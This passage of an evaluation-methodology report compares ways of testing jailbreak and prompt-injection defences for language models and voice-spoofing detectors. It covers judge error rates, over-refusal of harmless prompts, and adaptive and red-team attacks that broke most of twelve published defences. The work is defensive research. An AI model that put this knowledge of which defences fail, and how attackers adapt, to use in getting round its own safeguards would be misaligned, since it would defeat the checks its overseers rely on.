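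The average reduction can also make unequal defences look alike. On GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the input pair reduced success rates by 90.4% on average, and two input and two output filters together reduced them by 92.3%. But ReNeLLM still succeeded on 21.5% of requests against the input pair, while no attack succeeded on more than 1% against the four filters. The averages are close because the measure gives every attack equal weight, however weak it was to begin with. DSN's success rate fell from 2% to 0.5% with the four filters, but this counts as a reduction of only 75%, which lowers the four filters' average.

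CASCADE does not show how these combinations would perform against a new attack family. Luo and Han chose them using the five representative attacks, then checked them on newer models with mostly new requests but the same five attacks. They did not test any defence against the other 14 attacks, including MultiJail, which translates each request into nine languages. Running the chosen combinations against those 14 next would take few extra resources.

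The different numbers of tries also limit comparisons between groups. Refusal Suppression had 5 tries per request and ReNeLLM had 80, so part of ReNeLLM's advantage may come from the extra tries.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A defence can do well on every withheld attack family by refusing anything unusual. Testing it on harmless prompts can expose this, just as testing a spoofing detector on genuine speech can show that it rejects too much. The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of speakers did for spoofing detection in 2021.

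Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions, so that each detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. Correcting the threshold reduced false alarms but also reduced detection. On Llama 2, average detection across the 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A developer who tested only on Dolly would have overestimated both the detector's precision and its protection.

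Moving a detector to a new dataset can have a larger effect. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that one classifier wrongly flagged an average of 47.31% of harmless prompts on new datasets. A second method lowered that average to 32.63% but missed 26.05% of attacks, compared with 16.74% for the first.

Even testing on real users' prompts may not reveal whether a defence has learnt only to recognise an attack's form. Many attacks use everyday forms, such as code to complete, a text to translate or a character to play. If these forms appear only among the attacks in the training data, the defence may learn to refuse them regardless of content. Ordinary traffic contains too few harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks for these mistaken refusals to show up clearly in an overall refusal rate.

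Fomin prompted Llama 3.1 8B to act as a security analyst and detect attacks. It caught 93% of malicious instructions hidden in other material and flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, a dataset whose attacks include instructions hidden in emails. These emails were a much harder test than harmless prompts from elsewhere because they had the same format as the attacks.

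A matched harmless set makes this check deliberate. For each attack, the organiser keeps the form and replaces the harmful request with a harmless one, then tests all four combinations:

| | Plain wording | The attack's form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Should get an answer | Should get an answer |
| Harmful request | Should get a refusal | Should get a refusal |

A defence that refuses both requests in the right-hand column has probably learnt to refuse the form, and one that answers both has missed the harmful content. The organiser should withhold the matched prompts along with their attack family, because otherwise the defence could learn from them which requests in that form are safe. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) similarly withholds harmless sessions from the same computers when it withholds a family of attacks on AI agents, so that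 a detector cannot score well by recognising the computer.

Refusing harmless prompts does more damage for some forms of prompt than for others. Programmers often send chatbots unfinished code, so refusing harmless code tasks would make a product much less useful. Almost nobody adds a string of optimised gibberish to a harmless question, so a defence that refuses all such prompts does little damage. Organisers should therefore report the refusal rate for each form separately.

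Testing defences on harmless requests about alarming topics requires a separate set of prompts. XSTest contains 250 of these, and Luo and Han used it to test their combinations on two newer models. The input pair blocked 1.2% of the prompts and the larger combinations blocked between 7.2% and 8.0%, while the undefended models refused none. These prompts can test whether a defence overreacts to a subject, but not to an attack's form. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but they also used WildChat queries to train their defences. They acknowledge that this training may partly explain their best filter's low refusal rate.

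### How far judges disagree

Huang and colleagues collected 330 of GPT-4o mini's answers to jailbreaks, leaving out obvious refusals, and labelled each by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the model interpreted the harmful request correctly and answered it completely. By that standard, 73 of the 330 attacks (22%) succeeded. They then gave the same answers to automatic judges from earlier studies and to their own judge, JailMeter.

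They report each judge's recall (the share of the 73 successes it found) and precision (the share of its reported successes that were real). These give the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

reported success rate = recall × 73 ÷ precision ÷ 330

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 92% |
| PastTense | 75.3% | 39.9% | 42% |
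| HarmBench, prompted version | 80.8% | 52.7% | 34% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 69.2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard, as used in I-FSJ | 0% | None reported | 0% |

The last row follows from Llama Guard's accuracy of 77.88%, the same accuracy a judge would get by calling every attack a failure. Replacing JailbreakRadar with Llama Guard could make a disastrously unsafe model appear perfectly safe even if its answers stayed the same.

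Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. JailbreakRadar counts partial, indirect or fictional help, while Huang and colleagues require a complete answer. The right standard depends on the request, since partial instructions for a weapon could be dangerous but half a phishing email may be useless. A benchmark should state its standard and use a judge that applies it.

A judge's scores also depend on the language model behind it, so the name of the judging method is not enough to reproduce them. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same 330 answers, using one general language model for all five judges that need one. StrongREJECT's accuracy on those answers was 93.0%, compared with 80.89% in the study by Huang and colleagues, who had used GPT-4o mini.

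JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on the 330 answers. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right about 85.5% of the 330. That difference sounds modest, but it matters a great deal when few attacks succeed. Mu's figures imply the following error rates on the 330 answers:

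| Judge | Real successes found | Failures wrongly counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 91.8% | 3.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 75.3% | 11.7% |

A strong defence might let through 20 real successes among 1,000 answers that are not plain refusals, a true rate of 2%. If these error rates held, JailbreakBench's judge would count about 15 of the real successes and 114 false ones, for a rate of 13%. JADES would count about 18 real successes and 38 false ones, for a rate of 5.7%. Most of the successes counted by either judge would be false. A developer who switched from JailbreakBench's judge to JADES between two versions of a model could report that attacks had become less than half as successful, even though the true rate had not changed.

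If the judge's error rates are known, an organiser can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For JailbreakBench in the example, this gives (0.130 − 0.117) ÷ (0.753 − 0.117), or about 2%. When success rates are low, the corrected estimate is sensitive to the judge's false positive rate. If that rate were 10% instead of 11.7%, the estimate would more than double.

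A judge's error rate also varies with the answers it grades. Luo and Han compared four judges with their own labels on 500 answers and chose HarmBench's trained classifier, which matched their labels on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. They had deliberately included some doubtful cases, which may explain part of the difference. But if a judge wrongly marks more answers as harmful without a defence than with one, the defence will seem to prevent more harm than it does. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 gave help that somebody could act on. They therefore reported how many attack prompts each detector caught and made no claim about how much harm it prevented.

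The safest course is to have people label a random sample of answers from each attack family, with and without the defence, and to publish the judge's error rates for each group. Organisers should also keep the model's answers so that, when they adopt a better judge, they can rescore them and see how much of an apparent improvement comes from the change of judge.

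## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

Held-out attacks are new to the defenders, but organisers usually choose them before seeing the defence, and the attacks stay the same whatever the defence does. A real attacker can see which attempts fail, change them and try again. A fixed set of attacks cannot measure how much this adapting helps the attacker, however carefully the organisers divide the set into families.

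### Average risk and worst-case risk

A fixed test estimates the average risk over a sample of attacks. If the sample has n attacks, and attack i succeeds with probability sᵢ, then

average risk = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

A determined attacker looks for the best strategy they can afford:

worst-case risk at budget B = the highest chance of success of any strategy that costs at most B

A strategy here is a whole plan for which attack to try first, how often to repeat it and what to change after a failure. The budget may be money, hours or a number of attempts. Testers can calculate the average from their results, but not the worst case for a complicated defence, because that would mean checking every possible strategy. They can only search hard and report the most successful strategy they find.

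A detector can miss a much larger share of the fakes made with one tool than of fakes overall. At one threshold, T45, the open-condition winner in ASVspoof 5, accepts 2.59% of all the fakes but at least about 17% of those made with YourTTS. If calls succeed or fail independently, a fraudster who makes ten calls with fakes drawn at random from the test has about a 23% chance of getting at least one past the detector. With ten YourTTS fakes, the chance is at least 84%.

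### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A defence that stops 99% of attempts may therefore be adequate if each attempt requires a new bank account, but poor if the attacker can retry freely.

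Repeated attempts may not be independent, which can make repetition more or less effective than the average success rate suggests. A spoofing detector normally gives an identical recording the same score every time, so playing one rejected fake 100 times achieves nothing. Targets also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one harmful request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, in which case repetition doesn't help.

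The repeated requests in Luo and Han's jailbreak study show a milder version of this. If the attempts had been independent, each with the success rate of a single attempt, they would have succeeded on 87% of requests within five tries and on nearly all of them within 15. The actual figures were 58% and 83%, so some requests were probably much harder than others.

An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones. The defender can also respond by limiting attempts. If a bank locks an account after five failed calls, an attacker with a 1% chance per call has only a 4.9% chance of getting into that account, though they may move on to another customer's.

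### Attacks tuned against stand-in detectors

ASVspoof 5 falls between a fixed test and an adaptive one because contributors could try their fakes against stand-ins for the defender's software. The organisers assumed that an attacker could not get the software itself but could practise on public alternatives, so they provided three stand-in detectors and a stand-in speaker verification system. Each contributor could test up to 500 fakes per round on these systems.

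Wang and colleagues report that three of the five contributors raised the error rates of the stand-in systems in this way. For A10 and A24, they chose the version that best fooled the verification system, and for A11, the version that best fooled the detectors.

Even after tuning, A11 was the easiest of the eight development attacks for the RawNet2 baseline to detect and the second easiest for AASIST. Contributors made only modest use of the stand-in systems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cost, and add that it is often unclear how to change a speech program so that a detector makes more mistakes. A fraudster with money at stake might persist longer, so tuning can probably achieve more than these attacks show.

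### Filters made for one system and used on another

The seven adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5 each used one or both of two filters, Malafide and Malacopula. Malafide (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) is designed to hide the traces that a spoofing detector uses to identify fake speech. Malacopula (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make speaker verification software score a fake voice as closer to the victim's.

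For ASVspoof 5, the makers of the adversarial attacks fitted the Malafide filters to an AASIST detector and the Malacopula filters to a verification system called CAM++, then applied the filters to the test recordings without further changes. The table shows equal error rates (EERs) on uncompressed recordings before and after filtering. The last column uses a verification system other than CAM++, so it shows whether the effect carries over to another system.

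| Original and filtered attack | Filter | RawNet2 | AASIST | Speaker verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17, A18 | Malafide | 14.48%, 53.24% | 8.30%, 52.24% | 37.44%, 21.96% |
| A09, A23 | Malafide | 16.79%, 25.08% | 7.14%, 30.02% | 16.97%, 13.33% |
| A12, A20 | Malafide | 78.86%, 48.54% | 78.90%, 30.72% | 37.10%, 27.21% |
| A22, A31 | Malacopula | 18.72%, 32.39% | 8.05%, 24.12% | 13.72%, 28.39% |
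| A25, A32 | Malacopula | 20.48%, 29.58% | 9.76%, 15.98% | 3.51%, 17.02% |
| A26, A27 | Malacopula | 36.31%, 37.94% | 20.03%, 22.91% | 6.01%, 23.42% |
| A17, A30 | Both | 14.48%, 41.82% | 8.30%, 43.84% | 37.44%, 33.35% |

(A09 and A12 come from the development set, so their filtered versions also have different speakers.)

Malafide reduced both baselines to chance performance on A17. The RawNet2 result is better evidence that the effect transfers, because the AASIST baseline has the same design as the detector used to make the filter. But filtering also made the fakes worse at impersonating their victims, and on A12 it made them less able to fool the baselines. The baselines had scored A12's fakes, which are made of joined fragments, as more genuine than real recordings, and filtering removed much of that advantage.

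As Todisco and colleagues intended, Malacopula raised the verification system's EER, by 13 to 18 percentage points. It also raised the detectors' EERs on these recordings. Over the whole test, which includes compressed recordings, Wang and colleagues found that of the attacks that used Malacopula alone, only A31 was harder for the detectors than the original attack.

The entrants' own detectors gave mixed results too. In the closed condition, Wang and colleagues found that Malafide made A17 much harder for the better half of the entries to detect, and that Malacopula had a smaller effect. But the winning entry, T32, detected A27 better than the unfiltered A26, and A30 better than A17.

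One possible reason is that a filter leaves traces of its own. When Todisco and colleagues ran AASIST on 2019 recordings, Malacopula similarly made almost every attack easier to detect. It also considerably lowered the estimated sound quality. They warn, however, that these recordings were made in controlled conditions and that the filter's distortion resembles background or channel noise, so it may be harder to notice in an ordinary phone call.

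### Why a transferred attack gives only a lower bound

A transferred attack is only one of the strategies an attacker has the resources to try, so the worst-case risk is at least as high as that attack's success rate and may be far higher. Panariello and colleagues measured how much higher by fitting Malafide filters to each of three detectors and testing every filter on all three. They tried seven filter lengths, and the table shows the highest EER for each combination on 2019 attacks.

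| Detector under test | No filter | Filter made for AASIST | Filter made for RawNet2 | Filter made for the pre-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 13.87% | 2.35% | 0.23% |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 23.93% | 21.95% | 12.00% |
| Detector with a pre-trained speech model | 1.01% | 3.63% | 1.83% | 12.30% |

If an organiser had tested AASIST only with filters made for the pre-trained detector, its EER would have fallen from 0.71% to 0.23% or less, and the organiser might have concluded that this type of attack was harmless. But a filter made for AASIST itself produced an EER about 60 times as high.

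Even an attack fitted to the detector under test may not expose its greatest weakness. RawNet2 did worse against a filter made for AASIST than against any of the filters made for RawNet2.

Filtering improved T32's results on A27 and A30, but this does not make T32 safer, because an attacker who notices that a filter is counterproductive can leave it off. The worst-case risk is still at least as high as the risk from the unfiltered fakes.

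How much the difference matters in practice depends on the attacker's access to the detector. A fraudster who cannot inspect a bank's detector cannot fit a filter to it directly, but may be able to obtain a similar detector or learn from which calls the bank accepts. An attack also has to get past every layer of a defence. Panariello and colleagues combined each detector with speaker verification and tested the combination against filters of one length made for that detector. The error rate rose from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with a pre-trained model. They suggest that the distortion needed to fool the stronger detector also spoils the imitation of the victim. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed this protection.

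### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem years before anyone tested jailbreak defences. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers proposed ways to prevent this. Other researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. A well-known example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). Many in the field concluded that a test of a defence is convincing only if it includes strong attacks designed specifically against that defence.

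Researchers working on language models largely forgot the need to test against attackers who adapt, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers typically tested a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues also note that automatic methods needing little compute broke image defences better than any person could, whereas skilled people still often outdid automatic methods against language models.

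### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first uses the model's internals to calculate promising changes to a prompt. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, with a reward for getting closer to success. The third is a language model that repeatedly rewrites the best attempts so far, and the fourth consists of people. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successes by hand.

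| Type of defence | Defences | Attackers | Success of older, fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Search and people; for RPO, reinforcement learning and model internals | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Reinforcement learning; for MetaSecAlign, search and people | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
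| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Search and people | 0% to 28% | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Reinforcement learning; for MELON, search and people | Near zero for Data Sentinel | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The developers of most of these defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The 2% for MetaSecAlign and the near-zero rate for Data Sentinel are such claims, while the other figures for fixed attacks come from new runs by Nasr and colleagues. (The filters' figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

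Some of the low rates had little to do with the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks for AI agents, using both AgentDojo's own fixed attack and a search program they wrote. The next table shows the results for two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
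|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer could have added any defence to that model, even a useless one, and reported a perfect score on the fixed test. The adaptive attack succeeded between 47% and 75% of the time on the same configurations.

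These figures also suggest that some defences helped. Nasr and colleagues write that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching offer no improvement over the undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search program's success rate from 75% to 47%. The test had about 80 cases and results vary a lot between runs, so the true improvement could be much smaller. Nasr and colleagues also expect more attempts to raise the attack success rates on GPT-5 Mini.

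A defence can also make attacks slower without stopping them. On Gemini without a defence, the search program typically needed 13 attempts to find its first success. With PIGuard, it needed 46 when it succeeded at all. But PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, so part of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

Knowledge of the defence also made attacks more successful. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program got past MELON 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with a full description. A developer who tested only without the description would have underestimated the risk once the design became public.

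Nasr and colleagues' 12 defences exclude systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems suit only some kinds of work, but they may resist adaptive attacks where they can be used.

### Contests in which attackers and defenders take turns

The Audio Deepfake Detection (ADD) challenges, a mainly Chinese-language counterpart to ASVspoof, put attackers and defenders in the same competition. In the 2022 edition, some teams made fake speech and others built detectors. The detectors faced two rounds of testing, and the second included fakes submitted by the attacking teams (*ADD 2022*, 2022).

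In 2023, attackers and defenders each had two rounds. The organisers scored attackers by the share of wrong decisions their fakes caused, with each detector's threshold set at its equal error rate (EER). Before the second round, they released a RawNet2 detector as an additional target. The second round counted for 60% of the final score, to reward teams that adapted.

Success against the released target was a poor guide to success against the other teams' detectors, according to the results in Yi, Tao and colleagues (2023), *ADD 2023*:

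| Attacking team's final rank | Success against other teams' detectors, round 2 | Success against the released target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.60% | 49.80% |
| 2 | 27.81% | 77.05% |
| 3 | 51.58% | 23.45% |
| 6 | 36.66% | 9.32% |
| 10 | 17.28% | 0.10% |

The second-placed team fooled the released detector with more than three-quarters of its fakes, but fooled the other teams' detectors with little more than a quarter. The third-placed team's fakes worked better against the other teams' detectors than against the released one. An organiser who ranked attacks only by their effect on a single public detector would have misjudged both teams.

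The defenders seem to have adapted between rounds. The organisers' three baseline detectors presumably stayed the same, and their equal error rates (EERs) rose by 9 to 27 percentage points in the second round. Nine of the eleven teams that ranked above the best baseline lowered their EERs, and the winner's rose only slightly, from 11.56% to 13.05%. Without the baselines, readers could easily have mistaken the small changes in the leading scores for a lack of progress.

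But the organisers also changed the genuine speech in the second round, dropping one source and adding 17,500 recordings of emotional speech, according to *ADD 2023*, the dataset description by Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2024). The baselines may therefore have struggled with unfamiliar genuine speech, as detectors did in the 2021 deepfake task. The attacking teams also produced only 36% of the fakes in each round. Scoring the baselines separately on those teams' fakes, with the same genuine speech in both rounds, would separate the effect of the new attacks from the effect of the other changes.

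Taking turns also demands more of the participants. Of the 49 detection teams, 19 have an EER of exactly 100% in the second round, almost certainly because they submitted nothing valid. Their absence distorts the published averages. It also left attackers in the second round facing a smaller and probably stronger group of detectors, so the attackers' success rate could fall even if no individual detector had improved.

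Each attacking team's 998 clips per round also used the voices of only two speakers, which was enough to compare teams on the same sentences but not to show how well an attack works on other voices. WildSpoof avoids the burden of several rounds by keeping its two tracks independent, but this means neither side can respond to the other.

### A public red-teaming competition

Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it for weaknesses. For their 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues ran a public red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched how the agent reacted and tried again, without knowing whether a defence was present. The organisers rewarded short attacks to encourage participants to keep improving an attack after it first worked.

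The participants as a group beat every challenge. The results for 29 scenarios, each a combination of a defence and a model, allow a comparison with the search program:

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant among those who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 attempts each | 69% |

Two other people tried all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the search program. So people as a group beat the program partly because hundreds of them attacked the scenarios with different ideas, while the program had one run at each. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

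The success rate per submission gives a very different impression of the same competition. For each defence, participants also attacked the same task without the defence. These are the results for some of the models:

| Defence | Model | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
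| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

The first three rows are more likely to reflect different people making the attempts, or reusing prompts that had already worked elsewhere, than defences that helped the attackers. Beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same text also lower the rate.

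A few combinations with a defence had a success rate of 0.0%, even though participants beat every challenge. The rates may have been rounded, or they may have used a stricter rule for success, perhaps requiring the agent to finish its user's task as well as the attacker's. For a defender, it matters more that somebody succeeded than that most submissions failed.

### Objections to adaptive tests

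A fair objection to adaptive tests is that they measure the attackers as much as the defence. If a weak team fails to break a defence, the defence's developers get a good result they have not earned. Even the three people who tried all 29 scenarios differed in skill, and the search program's results vary between runs. A fixed test at least runs the same attacks against every defence.

Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues used different attackers and tasks for different defences, and they warn that their success rates should not be used to rank the defences. Human attackers are hard to compare with programs because a program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few. A competition can't be repeated exactly, because the participants have learnt from the first one and companies may have changed their models.

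A further objection is that an attacker with unlimited resources will break almost anything, so the result is known in advance. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether the defences could be broken at all. This is a reasonable way to test a claim of near-perfect security, but it is less useful to a buyer choosing between two imperfect products, who needs to know how much effort an attacker would need to break each one.

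The organiser can give every attacker the same fixed budget of attempts, hours and money for each defence, and publish the attack success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Two defences that both fail after 1,000 attempts may differ greatly after ten, and a bank that locks accounts after five failures needs only the success rate over the first few attempts. The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when people compete with programs, so the organiser should also record working hours and computing costs.

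The organiser should also state what attackers could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full access to the model's internals, its output with numerical scores, and its output alone. The two MELON results show why the organiser should separately record whether the attackers knew how the defence worked. A result obtained with full access does not apply directly to a fraudster who only hears whether a call succeeded, but it shows the defender what could happen if the software leaked.

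Attack teams differ in skill, which is a reason to use several independent ones. If each team has a 50% chance of finding a weakness within its budget, three independent teams would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and five would all miss it about 3% of the time. Teams that use the same tools and have read the same papers will tend to miss the same things, so the organiser should choose teams with different methods. Ideally, the organiser should publish every team's result, not only the most successful one. If only one team in five succeeded, the weakness was probably hard to find, but it still exists.

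Every team should also attack an undefended version of the same system and, if possible, an older defence whose strength is roughly known. If a team cannot break the undefended version, its failure against the defence is only weak evidence that the defence works. To avoid the odd results in the competition, the organiser can randomly assign participants to the defended or undefended version, or randomise the order in which they attack the two. Someone other than the attackers should confirm each success, because an attack program that learns from an automatic score may raise the score without achieving anything harmful.

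Repeatability is harder to achieve. An organiser can publish the attack program, its settings and a log of every attempt, and can run the program several times to show how much its results vary. Human ingenuity can't be specified in this way. The practical answer is to use both the program, which gives a figure others can reproduce, and human attackers, who look for what it misses. Organisers can later add successful attacks to a fixed test, though defenders will then be able to prepare for them.

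One confirmed success in an adaptive test proves that a weakness exists, whoever found it, but a failure shows only that these attackers did not succeed within their budget. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attempts is still about 0.3%, and a better attacker might succeed far more often.

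## Renewing the test while keeping scores comparable

Error rates on two ASVspoof tests fell sharply soon after the organisers released the answers. Some of the improvement was real, some came from training data the challenge had not allowed, and some probably came from fitting detectors to the released test.

### What happened to scores after release

In 2015 the best challenge entry had an average equal error rate (EER) of 2.013% on the five held-out attacks. A year later Todisco, Delgado and Evans (2016) reported 0.46% in *A New Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing*. They kept a standard statistical classifier but gave it new measurements, called CQCC, from a type of frequency analysis popular in the study of music. Their EER was 72% lower than the best earlier one, which must have been about 1.6%, so somebody had already improved on the challenge result.

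Much of the improvement must have come from MaryTTS, which was by then a known weak point. If five attacks average 0.46%, none can have an EER above 2.3% (5 × 0.46), and the best entry's EER on MaryTTS had been 8.490%. The new measurements were useful enough for the organisers to adopt in a later baseline, but that baseline had an EER of 15.62% in the 2021 telephone task. The comparison is loose because phone networks made the 2021 test harder, but 0.46% was clearly a poor forecast of performance on later tests.

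The fall after 2021 was larger. The winner of the deepfake task had an EER of 15.64%. Within months, *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) reported 2.85% on the same test, using a system that combined AASIST with a network pre-trained on genuine speech in 128 languages. Tak and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the design left out, which gives a rough idea of where the improvement came from. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over three training runs with different random starting points.

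| Version | EER |
|---|---|
| AASIST alone | 22.11% |
| With the pre-trained network | 9.48% |
| With an extra attention layer as well | 7.70% |
| The same, trained with noise that suits the telephone test | 7.32% |
| The same, trained with noise that suits the deepfake test | 3.69% |
| Best of the three runs behind the 3.69% | 2.85% |

The pre-trained network accounts for about two-thirds of the fall from 22.11% to 2.85%. *ASVspoof 2021* points out that using it broke the challenge's training rules, and Tak and colleagues call comparisons with most other published results unfair. A bank or website can still benefit, because it is free to use such a network. The benefit may have been especially large on this test because the 2021 entries had failed mainly on unfamiliar genuine speech.

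Adding noise to the training recordings lowered the EER by four percentage points when the noise suited the deepfake test, but by only 0.4 points when it suited the telephone test. The noise that suited the deepfake test resembles the effects of compression, so a developer who expected compressed recordings might have chosen it without seeing any test results. If it was chosen by comparing results on the test itself, part of the four-point drop comes from fitting the choice of noise to that test. The final 0.84 points come from reporting the best of three runs.

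*ASVspoof 2021* lists four deepfake detection results published after the challenge. Three detectors used pre-trained networks and had equal error rates between 2.85% and 6.18%. The fourth used conventional acoustic measurements and scored 14.27%, only slightly better than the winning entry. Access to the released test apparently made little difference without a pre-trained network.

### Telling progress from fitting

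Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the causes:

1. **The same outside data for old and new designs.** Any advantage that remains comes from the design. Tak and colleagues did something similar when they kept the pre-trained network but replaced AASIST with a much simpler one. The EER was 4.38%, so most of the improvement did not depend on AASIST.

2. **Results on a part of the test that stays secret.** Suppose a detector from before the release has an error rate of 10% on both the published and secret parts, and a newer one has 3% on the published part and 8% on the secret part. About two of the seven points of apparent improvement are then real progress. The secret part needs its own attacks and sources of genuine speech, because a detector tuned to the published attacks would also do well on new recordings of them.

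3. **Settings chosen elsewhere.** Developers can choose the type of noise and the best training run on another dataset, then use the test once. If the advantage disappears, it came from fitting.

### Why scores from different editions don't compare

An organiser can replace a test to keep systems from being fitted to it, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones. Every ASVspoof edition changed the data, the rules or the measure. The winning system in 2019 had an equal error rate of 0.22%, and the winner in the open condition of ASVspoof 5 had 2.59%. The later test had new speakers, attacks and types of compression, so the difference does not show that detectors became twelve times worse.

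MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has the same problem with its jailbreak test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a model receives each harmful request in plain form and again as a jailbreak. The increase in unsafe answers is the model's "resilience gap". The average gap fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, so models might seem to have become much harder to jailbreak.

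Maple and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The choice of models alone could explain much of the difference. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when not attacked.

MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference model. If every version of the test used the same reference, these ratios would be easier to compare than the raw rates. But MLCommons uses the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests as the reference, and this can be a different model whenever the line-up changes.

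The next version of the benchmark will have a new judge. MLCommons keeps the models' answers, so it could have the new judge rescore the old answers and measure the effect of changing judges separately. It cannot simply correct the published scores for the current judge's errors, because the error rate measured on hand-labelled answers does not hold across the whole benchmark. The judge marked 37.9% of the safe hand-labelled answers as unsafe. At that rate, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, but the average under attack was only 18.65%.

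Rerunning old models requires access to them. Two of the ten models selected for version 1.0 dropped out because the company hosting them changed its service. An organiser who plans to reuse a model as a baseline should store its weights and software.

### A worked example of linking two editions

An organiser can link two editions by reusing some secret attacks and running old detectors on the new test. Suppose half the attacks in the second edition come from the first and half are new, while the sources of genuine speech and two baseline detectors stay the same. The invented figures below are the shares of fakes each detector accepts when it rejects 5% of genuine recordings.

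| Detector | Retained attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 20% | 40% |
| Baseline B | 12% | 24% |
| Winner of the first edition | 6% | Not tested |
| Winner of the second edition | 4% | 8% |

The second winner accepts 6% of all fakes in its edition, the average of 4% and 8%. If the first winner also accepted 6% in its own edition, the raw scores show no progress.

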